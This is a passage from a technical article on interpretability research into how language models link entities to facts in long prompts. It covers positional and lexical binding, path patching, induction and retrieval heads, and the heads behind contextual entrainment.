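The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the patch might have carried the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. So the researchers changed the second prompt to say that Ann loved cod, which the original prompt never mentions. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier state must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original prompt.

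The reflexive mechanism makes up for a limit on attention, which can only read earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", so the state at "Tim" can't include information about tea. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name whose state includes that information. Instead, it copies a pointer to "Tim" to "tea" in the statement, then to "tea" in the question, and finally to the end of the prompt.

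Attention knockout supports this route. When the answer came first in its group, blocking the question's entity from attending to its earlier mention and the token after it cut accuracy to 6 percent. When the answer came later in the group, accuracy was still 90 percent with the question's entity blocked from attending to any entity in the list, so the lexical mechanism can evidently work from the question's own words.

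To answer the question about Halden Robotics, a model probably relies mainly on the lexical mechanism, because the passage names the company before its founder. If asked which company Ruth Cole founded, it would rely more on the reflexive mechanism.

### When position becomes unreliable

Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, on subjects such as objects in boxes, musicians and their instruments, and laboratory experiments. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks and the other seven models on two of them.

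With 20 groups, positional information almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and lexical and reflexive information accounted for many of the others. The remaining answers matched none of the three predictions, but they clustered around the group that the positional information indicated and became rarer with distance from it. In the Halden example, a model making this kind of error would name the founder from a neighbouring passage.

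The 20 percent comes from a patch that deliberately makes the three kinds of information disagree, which they normally don't, so it isn't an accuracy rate. When the researchers made the positional information agree with the lexical or reflexive information, the model consistently chose the entity that both indicated. The patch also shows what could happen if the sharper lexical and reflexive signals failed. When the entity they pointed to was missing from the original prompt, the model relied on position alone, and its answers spread over neighbouring groups.

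The number of groups mattered more than the length of the prompt. The researchers added neutral sentences to prompts with 3 to 19 groups to make them as long as prompts with 20, and the results changed only slightly. Positional information still became less reliable in the middle as the number of groups increased. This agrees with the behavioural evidence that rivals do more harm than neutral text.

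Follow-up studies support parts of this account. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test on Gemma-2-2B and found that position predicted the answer well at the edges of the list but much less well in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied this model most closely, so the replication confirms their result but does not extend it to other models.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also found that models locate stated facts by order of mention, using codes that carry over to new contexts. The codes for later facts crowded together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead found the most overlap in the middle of the list, with the last group easy to tell apart again.

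A similar spread appears when a text breaks the link between an entity and a fact. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined prompts in which someone removes an object from a box. In Gemma models, the removal also lowered the scores of objects in irrelevant boxes, in a pattern that depended on position. This pattern largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples, so the mix of mechanisms may depend on the prompt's format as well as on the model.

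*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same patching test to compare ways of encoding position. It divides the share of positional answers by the combined share of lexical and reflexive answers. A model that gives 20 percent positional answers and 60 percent lexical or reflexive answers would score 0.33. The ratio leaves out answers that match none of the three mechanisms, including the near misses that most resemble wrong-passage answers.

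### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the logit of the candidate in group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

Here the positional information indicates group i_P, the lexical information indicates i_L, and the reflexive information indicates i_R. N is a normal curve centred at i_P with width σ, so the positional term also raises the scores of nearby groups. The term 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for group i_L and 0 for all others, and the reflexive term works the same way with i_R. The weights w_pos, w_lex and w_ref set the strength of each term, and the last two can differ from group to group. The width σ depends on i_P, and the fitted curve was wider when i_P was in the middle of the list than when it was at either end.

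An example with illustrative numbers, not taken from a fitted model, shows how a binding error can arise. Suppose a prompt lists 20 companies and their founders, the question is about the tenth company, w_pos is 10 and σ is 2. The normal curve has a height of 0.199 at its centre and 0.176 one group away, so position adds 1.99 to the logit of the right founder and 1.76 to that of each neighbour, a lead of only about 0.23.

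If nothing else contributes, softmax over the 20 founders gives the right one a probability of 17 percent and each of its two neighbours 13 percent. A model that samples its answer would therefore name a neighbour more often than the right founder. Always picking the highest score would still give the right answer, unless something added more than 0.23 to a neighbour's logit.

The next table adds a lexical term of 3, which could equally be a reflexive term, and then shows the effect of a narrower curve.

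| Contributions | Right founder | Neighbour | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only, σ = 2 | 1.99 | 1.76 | +0.23 |
| Lexical term of 3 on the right founder | 4.99 | 1.76 | +3.23 |
| Lexical term of 3 on the neighbour | 1.99 | 4.76 | −2.77 |
| Position only, σ = 0.5 | 7.98 | 1.08 | +6.90 |

The right founder's probability rises to about 80 percent when the lexical term applies to that founder, but the model gives a wrong-passage answer when the term applies to a neighbour instead. The formula does not predict when the term would apply to the wrong group. Similar company names, such as Halden Robotics and Halden Foods, might cause this, but the experiments used distinct entities. The last row shows why position is enough near the ends of the list. The curve is narrower and taller there, which raises the right founder's score and lowers the neighbour's.

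To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 patches for each combination of the three indicated groups and averaged the resulting probabilities. With 20 groups, this gave 8,000 average distributions. They used 70 percent for fitting and the rest for validation and testing. They compared predicted and actual distributions using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for those with no overlap. The scores below are averages for Gemma-2-2B on the music task.

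| Prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 |
| Full formula, but with position favouring a single group | 0.85 |
| Formula without the positional term | 0.67 |
| Position alone, favouring a single group | 0.44 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |

Position alone did worse than a uniform guess because it put all the probability on one group and none on the neighbouring groups, which the model often chose. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two scored about the same, at roughly 0.55, while the full formula scored 0.92 to 0.94. Removing the lexical term from the formula for Gemma lowered the score to 0.75 when the answer came last in its group, but barely changed it when the answer came first.

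A score of 0.95 is strong evidence that the three terms describe the model's average behaviour after patching, but weaker evidence about any single prompt. A broad average curve can come from a broad preference on every prompt, or from sharp preferences for different neighbours on different prompts. The formula also adds its terms, whereas the model's logits showed some interaction between them. The lexical peak grew near the positional group and shrank near the reflexive one.

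### Adding filler text

Lists of short clauses differ from retrieved passages, which surround each fact with other text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote 1,000 filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", with no entities that the model would need to track. They inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, and the longest prompts had about 10,000 tokens of it in total.

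On the boxes task, Gemma-2-2B showed much the same pattern even when the prompts were ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence, and positional answers and near misses became slightly more common. The positional information also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half.

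The researchers suggest that this combination could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts. In the formula, w_lex falls while σ grows, so the right entity loses its main advantage over its neighbours as position also becomes worse at separating them. Other explanations involve a general attention bias toward certain positions, which this test did not isolate. The filler also contained no rival names, whereas most retrieved passages do. In a separate test, the researchers tried 12 phrasings of the clauses for each of two tasks, and the results did not change.

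### From forced choices to ordinary errors

Swaps can show which information causes a model's choice. But copying the whole state at the final position also copies everything that earlier components added there, so the swap doesn't identify which attention heads carried the information. It also doesn't show how often a model loses or confuses the link between an entity and its facts when no state is swapped.

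Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, measured spontaneous errors in 16 models. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens, and then asked for the action paired with one of the nouns. Accuracy was 98 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, 57 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 percent for Pythia-410M. OLMo-2-7B scored 69 percent in its base version and 94 percent after instruction tuning. These rates apply to an artificial task, and some of the errors were of other kinds, since the model could choose from 25 action words, only eight of which were in the prompt.

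When a model answered wrongly, a probe could still find the right action in its internal state more often than chance. In the 14 models with enough errors to test, the probe's accuracy on those errors averaged 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among the eight actions in the prompt. When the researchers asked about a different noun, the probe's answer changed to match, so it was not just detecting which words were present. But its median accuracy on errors was only 29 percent, so in many errors it found no usable link.

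Ravulapalli and colleagues then moved the state at the final position away from the model's answer and toward the one the probe had found. In a separate test on eight models, with six pairs per prompt, this raised accuracy by 16.8 points on average. A random shift of the same size repaired fewer errors, so the information was sufficient to guide a repair. However, the shift moves the state toward its average for a given answer word, so it may promote that word directly without correcting the link. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even a shift toward the known correct answer repaired only 18 percent of errors.

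*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on synthetic binding tasks in long prompts. When models failed, they usually named a wrong candidate instead of declining to answer, and in one test a probe recovered the right value on 74 percent of such errors. Restating the correct pair near the question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 in one long-distance test. The restatement gives the model a new link close to the question, so the original link may have been wrong, or the model may have failed to retrieve it.

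## Tracing heads: the circuits that copy a name from context

Researchers have to trace information through individual attention heads to tell a wrong link from a failed retrieval. Wang and colleagues made this practical with *path patching*, which they developed to find out how GPT-2 small chooses between two names.

### Patching one connection at a time

Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component at once. If patching a head in layer 7 lowers the margin between "Peter" and "Ruth", the head may have written toward "Peter" itself, or it may have steered the attention of a head in layer 9. The score is the same in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by changing only what one later component, the receiver, gets from the head. It takes four runs of the model:

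1. Run a second prompt that lacks the information under study, and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt, and save all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the chosen head set to its value from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what would now reach the receiver, for example the query vector of the head in layer 9.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the margin.

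Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through them, though the MLPs in between still respond to the change.

Researchers then work backwards from the answer. They first treat the end of the residual stream as the receiver and find the heads that directly affect the logits. In the next round, they treat those heads as the receivers and find the earlier heads that affect their queries, keys or values. The resulting map of connections shows whether an earlier head influences where a later one attends (through queries and keys) or what it copies (through values).

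Path patching scores depend on the second prompt. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, and spoiling and restoring later turned out to rank the heads quite differently under this design. The scores also give no cutoff for which heads belong in the circuit, so they tested the finished circuit by ablating every head outside it. The remaining 26 heads kept 87 percent of the normal logit margin. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting margins. For some sets of heads, the two margins differed by as much as 3.09, compared with a normal margin of about 3.5. The circuit is therefore one route that the model uses, but probably not the only one.

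### Induction and the wording of a passage

The simplest copying circuit needs two heads in different layers. A *previous-token head* writes information about each token into the position after it. In the third Halden passage, it records at "Ruth" that the preceding token was "is". An induction head in a later layer uses this record. The final token is also "is", so the head's query there matches positions whose preceding token was "is". The head attends to "Ruth" and raises that token's logit.

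Wang and colleagues checked for these heads in GPT-2 small using 100 random tokens repeated once, where only the repetition helps prediction. Two heads, in layers 2 and 4, attended mainly to the previous token. Two others, in layers 5 and 6, attended to the token that had followed the current token's first occurrence and promoted it as the next token.

In the original Halden prompt, "is" comes before all three founders, so a match on this token alone favours none of them. But suppose the second passage has a different wording:

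> The founder of Halden Optics is Clara Reed.
>
> Peter Lang started Halden Robotics in 2009.
>
> The founder of Halden Foods is Ruth Cole.

The prompt still ends with "The founder of Halden Robotics is". The cue now matches "Clara" and "Ruth" but not "Peter", so an induction head would support both distractors but not the gold entity. Matching a longer stretch of text would make this worse, because "The founder of Halden" also appears only in the wrong passages. The model would need other heads that use the company's name to overcome the distractors' advantage.

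This example is invented, but experimenters design prompts with this possibility in mind. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) stated facts in the form "The apple is in Box F" and then asked the model to continue "Box F contains the". The reversed order stopped the model from answering by finding the longest identical stretch of text. Retrieved passages lack this safeguard, since a search system may select them for the words they share with the question.

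The second step of induction can carry over a rule instead of copying a token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traced a similar circuit on sums whose example answers were all one too high. Previous-token heads again supplied the match, but the later heads carried over a "+1" rule. A name can also gain probability by appearing in the prompt without any matching cue.

### Exact tokens and whole names

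Most names span several tokens, and a model can copy them one token at a time or as a unit. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that separate heads do these two kinds of copying. They used repeated sequences of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". At the position just before the word, they patched each head's output into a prompt without the earlier copy and measured how much this changed the probability of "ax". A head that copies only the next token should promote "w" at that point, so a rise for "ax" suggests that the head copies the whole word. To find heads that copy single tokens, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first of these.

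The rankings of *token induction heads* and *concept induction heads* had little overlap. Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept heads attend to the last token of the word, where models tend to gather its meaning. With the top token heads removed, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate a list of words. With the top concept heads removed, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words after either removal, because either set of heads was enough. When the researchers removed 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

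A concept head that retrieves "Ruth Cole" would probably attend to "Cole", so researchers looking for the source of a wrong name could miss it if they record only attention to "Ruth". The routes are also harder to tell apart in experiments with one-token names, because the division of labour that Feucht and colleagues found was weaker for one-token words.

The words around a name help determine whether the model reproduces it exactly. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed 100 names in five short prompt templates and prevented the surrounding words, but not the final position, from attending to the name. Almost half the time, Qwen3-8B then gave a different form of the same name, such as "George" for "Orwell". Their method sets the chosen attention weights to zero after softmax, so, unlike ordinary knockout, it does not increase attention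 to other positions. An exact-match test would count "George" as an error, even though it is not an answer from the wrong passage.

### Choosing between two names

The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced has to choose between two candidates. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model can find the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice. GPT-2 small does this in three steps:

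1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and write information about its position. Induction heads supply the same information by attending to the word after the first "John".
2. At the final position, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John". They write into the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
3. *Name mover heads*, also at the final position, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

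The name movers copy nearly any name. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, it appeared among a name mover's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The choice between Mary and John therefore depends on the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers' attention. (The model also contains heads that oppose the name movers, and others that take over when the name movers are missing.)

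S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from the position of the first "John", from the name "John" wherever it occurs, or from both. To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' output from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the other name. The table gives the mean logit margin in favour of the right name.

| Name signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
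|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results fit a simple sum:

margin ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 when the position signal is unchanged and −1 when it is reversed. T works the same way for the name signal and is 0 for a random name. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal. With both signals reversed, the model favours "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary". The name movers still copy what they attend to, but the reversed signals make them attend to the wrong name.

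Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, showed how little information this pointer needs. They split each head's OV matrix into 64 parts, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream. One or two parts carried most of an S-inhibition head's signal to a name mover. They then replaced one head's output with a vector along the direction of such a part. Depending on how they scaled it, the vector shifted the name mover's attention away from either the first name or the second, regardless of which names the sentence contained. The vector came from the model's weights and held no information about Mary or John, so it could only have conveyed the names' order.

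If the model detects the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. The margin of "Mary" over "John" fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and "John" scored higher in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4 percent, so extra text alone did not cause the errors. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but the researchers did not trace the rest of the failure.

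Avoiding repeated names would be a poor rule for retrieved passages, because a text about Halden Robotics may well mention Peter Lang several times. The GPT-2 experiments show that a model can answer correctly using a shortcut that fails when the distractor pattern changes, but they don't show whether models avoid repeated names in retrieved passages.

### From a description to its object

In the Halden question, the repeated term is the company and the answer is the name linked to it, so the model has to make a different kind of choice. Prompts about boxes have the same structure. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* traced the route from the stated fact to the answer in CodeLlama-13B, following the circuit that Prakash and colleagues had found in Llama-7B. The researchers labelled the four groups of heads A to D in the order they found them, working backwards from the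 answer, so the information travels from D to A.

| Group | Where it acts | What it attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Box label in the description | The phrase describing that box | The object's place in the order, to group C |
| C | Box label in the query | The earlier mention of that label | That place, to group B |
| B | Final position | Box label in the query | That place, to group A |
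| A | Final position | The object | The object's token, to the logits |

The descriptions name the object before the box, so the closest Halden equivalent would be "Peter Lang is the founder of Halden Robotics". Group D would record at "Robotics" in that passage that the founder came second. Group C would match "Robotics" in the question to the passage and retrieve the founder's place in the order, and group B would carry it to the final position. Group A would then attend to "Peter" and copy the name.

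In Llama-7B, the circuit had 72 heads. With all other heads ablated, the model still answered 66 percent of questions about seven boxes correctly, the same as the full model. With 72 random heads instead, accuracy was almost zero. To test what information each group of heads carries, Prakash and colleagues patched heads between prompts with different objects and labels. In one pair, the original prompt placed a document, a pot and a cross in three boxes and asked about the first, while the other prompt asked about its third box. If the heads in groups B and C carry position, patching them from the other prompt into the original should make the model answer "cross", the third object in the original prompt. Across 500 such pairs, these heads mainly conveyed position, while group A conveyed the object itself. Group D's role was less certain, because it responded to none of the three tests and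 the researchers named it from its attention pattern.

The model processes facts added later in the prompt through much of the same mechanism. When the prompt added "Put the watch into Box 1", the circuit for the watch shared many heads with the original circuit in groups A and B but few in C and D. One circuit still worked well with the other's group D, so different heads can do the same job. Both circuits also passed order information through the same directions in the residual stream. A fault in the last two steps could therefore affect facts from differently worded passages.

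The same experiments suggest that the model gathers the relevant facts once the query shows which box matters, instead of first assembling a full table of boxes and contents. Probes at the final position identified the contents of the queried box with nearly 90 percent accuracy among objects mentioned in the prompt, while probes for the location of every object scored below 30 percent. In the Halden prompt, all three passages would therefore still be potential sources when the model reads the question.

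### Retrieval heads

Path patching needs pairs of prompts whose tokens line up, which is impractical for long documents, so researchers working with long documents usually search for copying heads by scoring attention. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short statement in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question about it. They counted a head as copying a token when the head attended most to that token in the statement and the model generated the same token. A head's score is the fraction of the statement's tokens that it copies.

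*Retrieval heads* are heads with an average score above 0.1. They made up about 3 to 6 percent of heads in every model tested, and mostly the same heads remained retrieval heads after further training. Masking the top 50, roughly 5 percent of all heads, brought every model's score on the hidden-statement test below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered scores far less. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads cut the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, by up to 23.1 percent.

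This score finds heads that copy literally, but a model must also find the relevant passage. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore ignored the generated answer and measured attention from the question to the passage that holds it:

score(head) = average over question tokens of the head's total attention to the gold passage

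The top 32 query-focused heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3 percent of the total, were selected using 70 examples from a realistic question-answering task. Only eight of them were also among the top 32 by the original score. Masking the query-focused heads almost eliminated retrieval of the hidden statement, whereas masking the top 32 heads by the original score reduced it much less. The heads that select a passage may therefore be largely different from the heads that copy from it. This is consistent with the box circuit, where separate groups of heads locate the object and copy it.

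High attention still doesn't guarantee that a head contributes to the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with a question whose answer is "Yuki", where the relevant words in the text are "Eiffel Tower". One head gives those words 30 percent of its attention but writes nothing in the direction of "Yuki". Another gives them only 8 percent but raises the logit of "Yuki" by 1.3. Their score counts what a head writes:

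contribution(p) = α(p) · u · W · x(p)

α(p) is the attention to position p, W · x(p) is the head's OV matrix applied to the state at p, and u is the direction of the answer token. They add the contributions from the relevant statement and subtract those from an equal length of other text.

Ablating the top 50 heads by this score, about 4 percent of the heads in Qwen3-8B, reduced the model's score on questions that need more than literal copying from 0.401 to zero. Ablating the best set of 50 from the older method reduced it only to 0.292. Accuracy on MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several passages, fell from 0.55 to 0.08, while recall of facts from training and simple arithmetic remained intact. Ablating heads that promoted the answer mainly from elsewhere in the text had almost no effect, so the damage wasn't simply due to removing heads that favour the right token.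 In Gemma-3-27B, however, the sets of 20 and 50 heads selected by a comparable score based only on attention did more damage when ablated.

A fixed list of heads also hides variation from token to token. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 238 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B acted as retrieval heads at some point, but only about 13 did so at a time. Masking the heads active at each step did much more harm than masking the same number from a fixed list. The method partly guarantees this result, because Lin and colleagues first let the model produce the token and then masked the heads that had attended to it.

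Most of these tests contain one relevant statement and no close rival. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses a task closer to wrong-passage errors, in which a model must pick one numbered record from many. Ablating 128 selected heads in a Qwen model reduced accuracy to 10.9 percent, while ablating 128 random heads left it at 98.1 percent. In a Gemma model, ablating eight selected heads reduced accuracy to 44.7 percent, compared with 87.9 percent for random ones. Choosing among similar records thus depends on particular heads, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the ablated models named another record when they were wrong.

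Ablation seems to produce a different error from the one in the Halden example. When Wu and colleagues masked all the strong retrieval heads, the model typically gave a fluent but made-up answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge instead of a sandwich in Dolores Park. When the model made up an answer, the heads attended mainly to the first token of the prompt. A wrong-passage answer requires heads that still copy from the text, but from the wrong place.

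### Wrong match, wrong pointer or wrong copy

Copying can go wrong at three points along these routes. First, the question may match the wrong passage, as when shared wording leads an induction head to "Ruth". Second, the match may be right, but the pointer sent to the final position may be wrong or imprecise. Third, the last head may attend to "Peter", but its output may still favor another name.

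The best evidence that a wrong match can cause ordinary errors comes from the experiment on repeated updates, where changing the key vectors of old assignments restored about half of the lost margin. The box experiments show a related fault. When a prompt said to remove a hat from Box 0 although the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 percent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 percent. The models had marked the hat as removed without matching the removal to a box. Erasing that mark in a single layer brought the hat back in 66 and 59 percent of the failures, respectively. This fault suppresses the right answer but does not by itself promote a competing one.

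Heads that match too broadly can also promote a wrong answer. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with false labels, such as vegetables labelled "sport". *False induction heads* attended to the labels of similar examples and copied them, so "beet" also became "sport". Removing five such heads, about 1 percent of the total, closed the accuracy gap between prompts with false and correct labels by an average of 38.9 percent, and had almost no effect when the labels were correct. These heads had correctly matched beet to other vegetables, and the error came from the false labels. But the three Halden companies all belong to one class, so a head that matches only by class would promote all three founders.

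The evidence for wrong pointers is stronger. Reversing the S-inhibition signal makes GPT-2 small rank the wrong name above the right one, and patching the position heads in Llama-7B makes it name an object from another box. Both interventions create the error artificially, but Merullo and colleagues repaired errors that occurred naturally. GPT-2 small recalled items less accurately from longer lists, and its accuracy varied with an item's place in the list. The researchers traced part of the problem to a three-dimensional space the model uses to index items, which becomes crowded as the list grows. Adjusting the model's state in that space often raised accuracy by more than 20 percent.

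Prakash and colleagues found a similar weakness by comparing models. Versions of Llama-7B further trained on arithmetic answered 82 percent of the box questions correctly, compared with 66 percent for the original. Replacing the original model's group B output with that of a better version, on the same prompt, improved its accuracy substantially, so some of its errors came from poor position information. Replacing the group A output raised its accuracy to the better version's level, but that output already contains the chosen object, so we can't tell from this result whether the original fault lay in the pointer or in the copying.

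Wrong copying is the explanation with the least support. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) isolated the copying step in a small network by giving each induction head perfect matching, so any remaining mistakes came from copying. Some heads copied imperfectly. One was worse than others on two labels, but two other heads made up for it. In larger models, apparent copying errors can be attention errors. When He and colleagues cut the surrounding words' attention to a name, the model gave many wrong answers on two of the five templates, such as "Mouse" for "Nobel". The final position had also stopped attending strongly to the name. Restoring that attention brought back some form of the right name in almost every case, so the copying step still worked.

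In their study of retrieval heads, Wu and colleagues made the observation closest to the Halden error: unmodified models sometimes returned irrelevant content while their retrieval heads were active but attending to the wrong part of the text. The researchers did not redirect the heads to see whether the answer changed, and either a bad match or a bad pointer could explain the wrong focus.

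## Learned head masks: how a parallel fact promotes its own answer

A wrong match or a wrong pointer can direct a copying head to "Ruth", but the model may also favor "Ruth" simply because it appeared in the prompt. Niu and colleagues call this effect *contextual entrainment*. A token that occurs in the context gets a higher logit than it would from the question alone, even if it is unrelated to the question. In the Halden prompt, this would raise the logits of all three founders' names, two of which are wrong answers.

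### Four kinds of context

Niu and colleagues drew facts from 15 relations, such as countries and their capitals, and placed one of four kinds of short context before each question: a *related* fact (the capital of Peru before a question about the capital of Canada), an *irrelevant* fact, a *random* word such as "Promotion", or a *counterfactual* statement, here a false statement about something else ("Japan is in Africa" before a question about Greece's continent).

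The experiments covered GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the token from the context gained in every model and condition. The table gives means for Llama-3.1-8B, first for the question alone and then with the context added.

| Context | Logit of right answer | Logit of context token | Difference | Probability of context token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 16.72 → 17.47 | 8.94 → 13.02 | 7.78 → 4.45 | 0.5% → 3% |
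| Irrelevant | 16.68 → 15.45 | 3.05 → 7.96 | 13.63 → 7.49 | 0.008% → 0.25% |
| Random | 16.69 → 15.52 | 3.19 → 7.19 | 13.50 → 8.33 | 0.03% → 0.35% |

The context token gained 4 to 5 logits in every row, so a related fact doesn't raise its answer's logit by an unusually large amount. Its answer comes closest to becoming the top prediction because it starts much higher. "Lima" is already a plausible reply to a question about a capital, whereas "Ottawa" is a poor reply to a question about the colour of mangoes. Niu and colleagues report a 10- to 100-fold rise for tokens that start with a probability of 0.001 to 0.1 percent. Answers from related facts started higher and rose about sixfold on average.

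Entrainment alone usually left the right answer ahead, with a mean probability of 47 percent after a related fact, but the effect varied widely between relations. For capitals, the right answer's average margin fell from 10.9 to 8.1, which is still large. For stars and their constellations, it fell from 5.7 to 0.9, so a wrong constellation was probably more likely than the right one on many prompts.

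Counterfactual statements promoted their answers more than true ones did. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment happens regardless of meaning but that meaning affects its strength. It is hard to say whether the Halden passages would act more like counterfactual statements or true ones, because they are true but a model with no stored facts about these companies has nothing to compare them with.

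### Promotion without a repeated cue

Unlike induction, entrainment doesn't require a cue that occurs twice. The random words are the clearest evidence of this, because nothing in the question repeats the text before "Promotion". Related facts are weaker evidence, because "The capital of" may occur in both the context and the question, so induction could contribute to the rise.

Kukreja and colleagues separated the two effects in their study of irrelevant text by removing the earlier cue while keeping the copied token, its position and the end of the prompt the same. Copying weakened but did not disappear, and the same heads could also use the cue when it was there. Both effects would probably strengthen copying from a passage worded like the question, such as the one on Halden Foods.

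Entrainment also doesn't explain why irrelevant and random contexts in the table lowered the right answer's own logit by more than 1, because promoting another token cannot lower that logit. In the intrusion heads that Kukreja and colleagues identified, this loss came mainly from the question's own words contributing less. None of the 20 strongest intrusion heads belonged to the set associated with entrainment, so the heads that weaken the right token seem to be different from those that promote the wrong one.

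### Learning which heads to switch off

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, far too many to test every combination. Niu and colleagues therefore let an optimiser search for the heads behind entrainment. They put a gate on every head that either passes its output on or sets it to zero. The model's weights stay fixed, and the search adjusts only one number per head, α, which determines how likely the gate is to switch that head off. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used the same approach and minimised

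loss = −(average gain in logit margin) + λ · (average of σ(α) over all heads)

where σ turns α into a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the search for switching off heads whose removal favours the gold entity over the distractor. The second makes every switched-off head costly, and λ sets the price.

A tiny change in α usually doesn't switch an on-off gate, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. The search therefore computes the model's output with the on-off gate, but uses a smooth version of the gate to decide how to change α. Random noise in the gates makes the search try different combinations of on and off settings.

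Niu and colleagues' search selected 36 heads for capitals, or 3.5 percent of the total, and between 30 and 110 for the other relations, or roughly 3 to 10 percent. The researchers call these *entrainment heads*. The next table shows the results for capital questions that the search had not used.

| Model and prompt | Right capital's logit | Distractor's logit | Logit margin | Distractor's mean rank |
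|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, question alone | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 | 1,756.7 |
| Original, with distracting fact | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 | 37.5 |
| Masked, question alone | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 | 1,707.3 |
| Masked, with distracting fact | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 | 1,289.6 |

With the heads switched off, the distracting fact raised the wrong capital's logit by only 0.14, compared with 4.24 before, but it still raised the right capital's logit by 1.72. The mask thus removed almost all of the boost to the wrong capital and kept the benefit of seeing an example of the task.

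The heads also promote words that the prompt only implies. When the prompt falsely stated that Moscow is the capital of Germany, the model ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth among its answers for the capital of Nigeria, although "Berlin" was not in the prompt. Masking the heads moved "Berlin" to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th.

The masked margin of 13.20 is higher than the original model's margin with no distracting fact. The excess was much larger for the colour of fruit flesh, where the average margin was about 2.4 for the question alone, 1.0 with a distracting fact and 11.2 after masking. The search rewards any increase in the margin, even after the effect of the context has been cancelled. Some of the selected heads may therefore support rival answers whether or not those answers come from the context.

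Niu and colleagues report only small side effects. Turning off the 36 capital heads lowered the average score on ten sets of exam questions from 56.3 to 55.5 percent. For other relations, they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three or top ten tokens, since many questions have several good answers (an apple can be red or green). That reason applies less to questions about which country a landmark is in, where the accuracy of the model's first choice fell from 72.0 to 54.5 percent.

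### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models from seven families to see whether whole sentences gain in the same way. They might put "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in, then measure how likely the model was to reply with that same sentence. For a sentence of n tokens, the score is

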